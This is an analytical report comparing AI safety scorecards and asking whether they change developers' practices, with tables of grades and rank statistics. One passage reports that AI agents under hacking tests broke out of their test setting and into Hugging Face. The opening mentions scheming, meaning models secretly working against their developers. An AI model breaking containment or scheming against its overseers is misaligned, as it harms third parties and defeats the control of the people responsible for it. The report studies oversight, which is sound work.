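AI Lab Watch, a smaller project by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives a fifth of its weight to preventing models from scheming, which means secretly working against their developers. In July 2025 it scored Anthropic at 27%, Google DeepMind at 21% and OpenAI at 17%, according to a copy of its table (AI Lab Watch, 2025).

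Other groups track developers' promises without grading them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists and compares the twelve published safety frameworks. Such lists are useful because many developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that six of those developers, including the French company Mistral, had not.

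### How far the scorecards agree

The table compares the three main scorecards for the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. The last column gives each company's place among the 13 in the transparency index, following Wan and colleagues' order.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 4th |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 7th |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 5th (as Google) |
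| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 9th |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | Not rated | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | Not rated | 10th |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | Joint 12th |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not rated | 8th |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated | 11th |

Only five companies appear on all three scorecards. SaferAI's order of those five matches the AI Safety Index's except that Google DeepMind and Meta are swapped. The transparency index's order differs from the AI Safety Index's only in swapping OpenAI and Google. Two random orders of five companies would be this close only about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders), so the agreement is probably not luck.

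Eight companies appear on both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index. A rank correlation measures how well their places match, using the difference d between each company's two places among the eight:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.79

That is well above the 0.37 between Leapfrog's grades and Medicare's stars, or the 0.54 average between ESG raters. The comparison is rough, because this figure comes from only eight companies and the others from hundreds or thousands of organisations. AI developers are also easier to tell apart. Some have published detailed safety policies and others nothing, so almost any rater would rate the second group lower.

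The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index takes its four safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and uses evidence SaferAI supplied, though the institute's own reviewers do the grading. The index also draws on AI Lab Watch for its record of safety research. These ratings therefore aren't independent, and an omission by one rater could affect another.

Raters rank the companies differently mostly because they count different things. SaferAI counts only written commitments. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described how disasters might unfold and how the company would monitor models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute also counts conduct, such as testing models and supporting outside research, where Google DeepMind does much better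 than Meta.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, shows how far scores for openness and safety can diverge. It ranks just ahead of Meta in the transparency index but second to last in the AI Safety Index. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and developers that do this tend to score higher on transparency. But it hasn't published a safety framework, and reviewers found little sign that it engages with extreme risks.

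Even two measures of openness can conflict. In the AI Safety Index, DeepSeek got a D− for information sharing and Meta a D+. That domain includes published chatbot instructions, voluntary commitments and positions on AI laws. The transparency index gives much more weight to training data and computing power. IBM, which ranks first in the transparency index, is absent from the AI Safety Index because the institute mainly chooses companies with the most capable models.

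The raters agree more about how companies rank than about how good each one is. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, while SaferAI, using the same four headings, gave it 34%, a failing mark at most schools. The reviewers saw a newer version, but the gap is probably mainly due to SaferAI marking against practice in industries such as nuclear power. Readers can't learn much from either grade unless they know what full marks would require.

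### Companies that don't answer

The Future of Life Institute sends a survey to every company it grades and uses public evidence to grade those that don't reply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied in 2026, and these five also hold the top five places.

That could be because safer companies are more willing to answer, or because answering itself raises a company's score. A company can use the survey to describe unpublished policies, such as one on whistleblowing. The institute also counts answering as one of its ten information-sharing indicators. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, moving from the lowest mark to an A on this one would add 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07 to a company's overall score. xAI missed a D− by 0.05 in the first survey it didn't answer.

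The institute's approach is fairer than Leapfrog's 2024 rule because it doesn't invent scores and it marks on the scorecard which companies answered. But reviewers still have to decide how to treat missing evidence, and they do so differently. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

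The transparency index depends even more on cooperation. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report their practices. Only about 30% agreed, which works out to seven companies. The researchers compiled reports themselves for another six, with help from an AI search agent whose findings they checked by hand, and left the remaining ten unscored.

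Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues accept that scores depend a good deal on a company's effort. A low score may therefore mean that a company keeps secrets, or only that it didn't spend a few weeks collecting links. Anthropic came fourth even though it was one of the six companies that didn't send a report.

SaferAI has no survey and leaves out any company without a framework. Oddly, this means Cohere came last with 8% after keeping its promise to publish a framework, while Mistral broke the same promise and isn't on the list. SaferAI could easily fix this by listing companies like Mistral as "promised but not published".

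### Does a good grade mean safer conduct?

All three raters rely mainly on documents. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic, for example, said in its survey response that most of the safeguards in its framework were fully in operation, which nobody outside the company can easily confirm. The institute also leaves out some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because too little about them is public.

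Written commitments are an especially weak guide to what developers do. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which said in its framework that it would share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and the final framework, published a month after the model, omitted those limits.

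A company could do well on SaferAI's criteria and keep every promise, yet still have poor safeguards. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework sets a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. A company can also get credit for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who knows little about AI.

The AI Safety Index uses benchmark results and news reports as partial checks on companies' paperwork. Its current-harms domain includes four sets of benchmark results, from tests that researchers can run on a public model without the developer's help. The institute that publishes the index treats these results as a minimum, since they miss harms such as chatbots allegedly encouraging users to kill themselves. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because news reports showed it was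 enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

An incident in July 2026 made the index's grades look awkward. The institute had named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its use of outside testers. These grades were public by 7 July, when Axios published *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's investigation the following month.

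This case shows that a company can lead the domain and still have a serious failure. Reviewers gave credit for tests of dangerous abilities, and the attack happened during such a test. But the domain's six indicators don't cover how securely a company contains its models while testing them. The nearest indicator, on monitoring and controlling models inside the company, belongs to the existential-safety domain, where OpenAI got a D+.

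The reviewers had nearly identified the problem in their comments. OpenAI had disclosed that outsiders finished testing its models only "after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use beforehand. A reader of the full report would have been better prepared for the news than someone who saw only the letter grades. OpenAI led the domain with only a C+, so nobody had claimed that its work was good. No company had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helped people to cause harm, and hardly any had a truly independent review of its tests.

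One attack can't show that the index ranks companies in the wrong order. Suppose exactly one of the nine companies will have a serious incident. If the grades were unrelated to risk, the chance that it would be the leader is 1 in 9, or 11%. If the leader were half as likely as each of the others to have one, the chance is 0.5 ÷ 8.5, or 6%. An incident at the leader should therefore make a reader only slightly more doubtful of the grades.

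It is also hard to compare companies fairly. A company that runs more tests has more chances for one to go wrong, and the damage can be greater if its models are more capable. Mistral got an F for its practices, but its models may still be less dangerous than those of companies with better grades. A proper test of the grades would compare them with later incidents at every company over several years, adjusting for model capability and how readily each company admits to failures. With only nine companies, the result would still be rough.

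### How independent are the raters?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and companies score better on some of its indicators if they agree with it. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Another is how a company responds to proposed AI safety laws. A company could have excellent safeguards and still think the ban unwise or a particular law badly written.

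The institute counts the statement on the grounds that a public endorsement commits a company to restraint. That is a fair argument from people who think a ban is needed, but the indicator then measures agreement with that view as well as safety. It would be better to report endorsements separately and leave them out of the grade.

Signing the statement and answering the survey seem to have had little effect on companies' grades. Z.ai answered the survey and was the only company whose chief executive signed the statement, but it got a D for information sharing, the same grade as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which did neither.

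The institute has outside reviewers give the grades, and chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It publishes the evidence they saw and the companies' survey answers, so anyone can look for mistakes or omissions. It also gave the reviewers an account of Chinese AI regulation, because Chinese companies answer more directly to the state and so may publish fewer voluntary promises.

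But the institute still chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. Several of the reviewers have strong public views. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A strict panel would lower all the companies' grades, but it would change their ranking only if it were stricter with some than with others.

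Readers can't check whether it was, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank, but it also hides how much they disagreed. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by one step, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6 = 0.0125, enough to swap the rankings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

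SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. It helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which then came third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. The high score may well be correct, because someone who knows the criteria can write a framework that meets them. But their own researchers did all the scoring, and an outside team should have scored G42.

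Wan and colleagues disclose that Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. They had finalised the scores by then, he did no further work on the project, and another author reviewed his contributions. They don't say when he began talking to Google, and someone hoping for a job at a company has a reason to score it generously. But each point depends on whether a company has disclosed a particular fact, which leaves little room for favouritism. Google's score also fell by six points from the previous edition.

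## Have AI developers changed their practices because of scorecards?

AI developers have published information and answered questions because a rater asked them to. There is much less evidence that a low grade has led any developer to make its models safer. Over the same period, four leading developers weakened their promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

### Did the transparency index make companies more open?

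The Stanford-led transparency index has had three editions, and its average score rose sharply before falling most of the way back.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that wrote their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators | 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged |

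In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to write reports, which could include information the companies had never published. Wan and colleagues report that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures would account for about four-fifths of the 21-point rise if each earned a point and both editions had covered the same companies, but the set of companies changed.

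This is the clearest case of an AI scorecard changing what developers do, because the companies put the new information in reports they wrote for the index. Some of it was easy to give. Several companies, for example, confirmed that they had not used human labour to create training data. But others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers made many indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which tied for last.

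Six companies that had been in the 2024 edition lost an average of 15.5 points, so new companies can't explain the whole fall. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Differences this large suggest that some companies became less open, though stricter indicators could also have hurt some more than others. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not for its 2025 model.

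The effort a company puts into responding also affects its score. In 2025 the researchers sent every company a draft of its results, and the companies' replies helped to raise the average score by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Across the index's 15 main topics, the seven companies that wrote their own reports satisfied about 55% of the indicators on average, and the other six about 28%. But three of those seven are IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the most open companies in the index. The other four averaged 39%, less than the 52% that Anthropic got without sending a report.

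Companies have become less willing to write reports. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted wrote one. In 2025 only 7 of 23 did, and all seven had taken part before. One company that declined told the researchers it was too busy, and another did not consider itself an AI developer.

The 2025 edition still produced some new disclosures. Earlier research covered 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of the improvement. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two groups of companies are different.

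A comparison group would make the index's effect easier to measure. In 2025, the researchers contacted ten companies that they did not score, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. If scored companies disclosed more than these ten over the next few years, there would be stronger evidence that the index was the cause.

### Have grades in the AI Safety Index improved?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped grade the Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index, hoped that it would "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches", according to the institute. The table gives every overall score, starting with the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Z.ai was called Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

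| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
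| xAI | 0.75 (D−) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 (F) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey answers | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

OpenAI's latest fall from a C+ to a C means almost nothing, because its score dropped by only 0.03 points. Changes in grading alone can move scores much more. Two or three people have joined or left the panel between consecutive editions. If four reviewers grade each domain and the institute replaces one with someone who consistently marks a full letter lower, every company's score falls by 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 points, or by 0.5 if it replaces two.

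New indicators matter less. In 2026 the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, to the seven already in the current-harms domain. If reviewers weighted all nine equally, a company with a C on the original seven and an F on the new two would fall from 2.0 to 1.56 in that domain, but its overall score would fall by only about 0.07.

Changes of less than half a point between editions are therefore weak evidence of a change in conduct. Six changes reached half a point, and most have another plausible explanation. OpenAI gained 0.78 points and Anthropic 0.51 between the first two editions, but the institute had also rebuilt the information-sharing domain, moving lobbying elsewhere and adding whether companies publish their chatbots' instructions and intended behaviour. OpenAI went from a D− to a B in that domain and Anthropic from a D+ to an A−. Going by the letter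 grades, those improvements account for about half of OpenAI's overall gain and most of Anthropic's.

DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 in December 2025 and then fell by 0.55, although it had no published safety framework at any point. In the December edition, reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that Chinese regulations require, which may also help explain Z.ai's gain of 0.50. xAI's fall of 0.52 in 2026 came mostly from governance and information sharing, the areas where survey answers help most, and xAI hadn't submitted any. Its conduct may have worsened, but reviewers also had less information about it.

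OpenAI's score provides the strongest evidence of a real improvement. It rose by 0.96 points between the first and latest editions, while the other five original companies gained an average of 0.27. That gap is too large to be explained by a change in how strictly the panel graded, though the new indicators probably suited OpenAI better than some of its rivals.

### What did companies do after a low grade?

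If a developer makes a change that a scorecard's publisher requested, that is better evidence of the scorecard's influence than a higher score. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had already done. The institute reported that by December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of their policies and Anthropic had promised a public version. By July 2026, Anthropic had published its policy, Google DeepMind and Meta had revealed only parts of theirs, and xAI had published nothing.

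The timing fits the advice having helped, but California also passed SB 53 in September 2025, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report serious risks. Anthropic, which supported the law, might have published its policy anyway. OpenAI published its policy after journalists revealed that it had used restrictive agreements to stop former employees from criticising it, not in response to the institute's advice.

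Safety frameworks are weaker evidence. All six companies in the first edition had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one, but by that December only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so. The other three, Meta, xAI and Z.ai, received an F for safety frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025, but they had promised to do so before anyone graded them. Z.ai still had not published one a year after the institute reminded it in July 2025.

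Survey participation is easier to attribute to the index, since companies have no other reason to fill in the institute's questionnaire. In 2024, only xAI and Z.ai answered its questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December 2025, and Meta in 2026.

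The institute had made the survey much easier by cutting it from 85 questions to 34. It also lowered the grades of companies that didn't answer. In 2024 the penalty was one grade step in one domain, or about 0.05 points overall, which seems too small to have persuaded any company to answer by itself.

xAI did the opposite. It had answered the first three surveys and never got better than a D, then failed to answer the fourth. Perhaps it concluded that cooperation wasn't worth the trouble, but it may have had unrelated reasons.

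Companies have said little in public about their grades. None of the six commented when Time asked about the first edition. In 2026 Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. This is a reasonable objection to an indicator on whether customers can remove a model's safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework, since a company can write one regardless of how it releases its models.

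Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the rise in participation shows companies care. He is well placed to know, but he is also promoting his own project. A company's internal emails, like those that revealed Leapfrog's motives in the Florida case, would be much better evidence.

### The retreat from promises to pause

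The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

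Yet most of these companies' grades for their safety frameworks did not fall. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade rose from a C+ to a B−, Meta's rose from a D+ to a C−, OpenAI's stayed at a C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from a C+ to a C. The reviewers probably liked other parts of the new frameworks, such as Anthropic's commitment to outside audits. But a reader who looked only at the grades would have thought that Anthropic's promises had become stronger.

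The choice of indicators helps explain this. The first edition had a separate indicator for promises to pause under certain conditions. The institute later replaced it and seven others with four broad headings on risk management, so reviewers could easily let other improvements offset a weaker promise to pause. Restoring the separate indicator would make such a retreat harder to miss.

A conditional promise isn't necessarily worse than an unconditional one that nobody expects the company to keep. If one company stops while its rivals continue, it may lose customers and staff without making the world much safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow down or pause, provided other well-funded developers in several countries do the same. The institute objects that such proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide that the trigger had occurred.

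The retreat still indicates that scorecards put limited pressure on AI developers. Companies have made some of the easy changes that the institute asked for, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. But the prospect of a lower grade did not stop them from giving up their most demanding promise, which was to pause, because a pause could make a company lose its lead.

### Did laws or rivals cause the improvements?

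Laws are the most serious alternative explanation for better safety frameworks. Five of the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index published and updated frameworks as deadlines under US and EU rules approached. Wan and colleagues note that policymakers have begun to require companies to set and disclose the levels of risk they consider unacceptable. A company facing such a law would need to publish much the same document with or without a scorecard.

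The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, seems to have had a smaller effect on openness. Companies that signed it scored slightly higher in the transparency index than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

Competition can strengthen or weaken safety practices. It probably encouraged companies to weaken their promises to pause, but it may also have made it awkward for Anthropic to keep its whistleblowing policy private after OpenAI published its own. Changes in management also matter. Reviewers noticed that Meta began to take extreme risks more seriously after its AI leadership changed. That might explain Meta's rise from last place to fourth at least as well as embarrassment over its first F does.

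Treating laws only as a rival explanation could underestimate the scorecards' effect, because raters can influence what lawmakers require. Wan and colleagues say that the first transparency index contributed to the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose AI and a bill in the US Congress. They have an obvious interest in making this claim, and they don't show that the rules would have been weaker without the index. But if they are right, part of the effect of those laws is due to the index.

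### Who could put pressure on AI developers?

The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand to know where a model's training data came from because they could face legal trouble over it. Yet one company declined to take part because it thought such openness was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. Customers who want openness could also ask for it directly, without using the index. No study seems to have tested whether people or businesses switch chatbots after a bad grade.

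Some funds' own rules require them to trade shares when MSCI changes a company's grade, but no comparable rules seem to be tied to AI scorecards. Wan and colleagues described OpenAI as the world's most valuable private company in 2025, when its highest grade in the AI Safety Index was a C+, so investors were willing to fund it without a good grade. Many investors may also want faster development, which conflicts with much of what the institute that publishes the index recommends.

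Employees may be more receptive to scorecards. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety and could easily find work elsewhere. A poor grade could help them argue for a change they already wanted. The transparency index offers some support for this. Its researchers spent months in 2024 talking to employees, and companies set up internal processes for preparing their reports. Those employees had to ask colleagues for facts their companies had never published, and much of the new information came out as a result.

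Legislators and governments have by far the most power over developers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, within days of its release, citing national security. Companies seem to worry more about laws than about grades. OpenAI opposed SB 53, and the institute's reviewers criticised the company's connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. Fortune (2025) reported that Tegmark blamed a lack of regulation for the poor grades in December 2025. A scorecard can help legislators by showing which promises companies have broken and what the best company already does, so that a law can require the rest to match it.

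### Do large developers avoid the bottom but have no reason to lead?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle of the 2025 transparency index, outside the top three and bottom three places. If the ranks were random, the chance of this would be about 2% (21 of 1,287 possible combinations). Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

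That figure makes the case look stronger than it is, because the researchers suggested the explanation after seeing the results. The five companies also sell similar, competing products, and disclosing their training data could help people sue them over copyright. They might therefore disclose similar amounts even if none of them cared about its rank. Anthropic didn't send a report, so it can't have been trying very hard to protect its rank.

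A better test is whether companies at the bottom improve more than those above them. Amazon scored 12 in 2023, the lowest score in the index's history, then 41 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. This fits a company that wanted to escape last place and then lost interest. But the average score also rose by 21 points in 2024, so Amazon's 29-point gain was only about 8 points above average, and a company with such a low score had more room to improve.

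AI21 Labs also started near the bottom but rose past the middle, from a score of 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Of the six companies that have appeared in every edition, OpenAI and Meta were the most open in 2023 and the least open by 2025, though they still scored well above xAI. They evidently saw little benefit in staying ahead.

The AI Safety Index partly fits the idea. Meta moved up after coming last. Anthropic has led every edition, but its score has hardly changed since July 2025 and is still only a C+. A company that wanted a B could start with the institute's published recommendations. Anthropic may instead have improved without its score rising, because reviewers came to expect more as models became more powerful.

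xAI fits the idea badly, because it stopped answering the survey and fell to an F. It also tied for last in its first transparency index. If fear of the bottom really motivates large developers, xAI should disclose noticeably more in the next edition of each.
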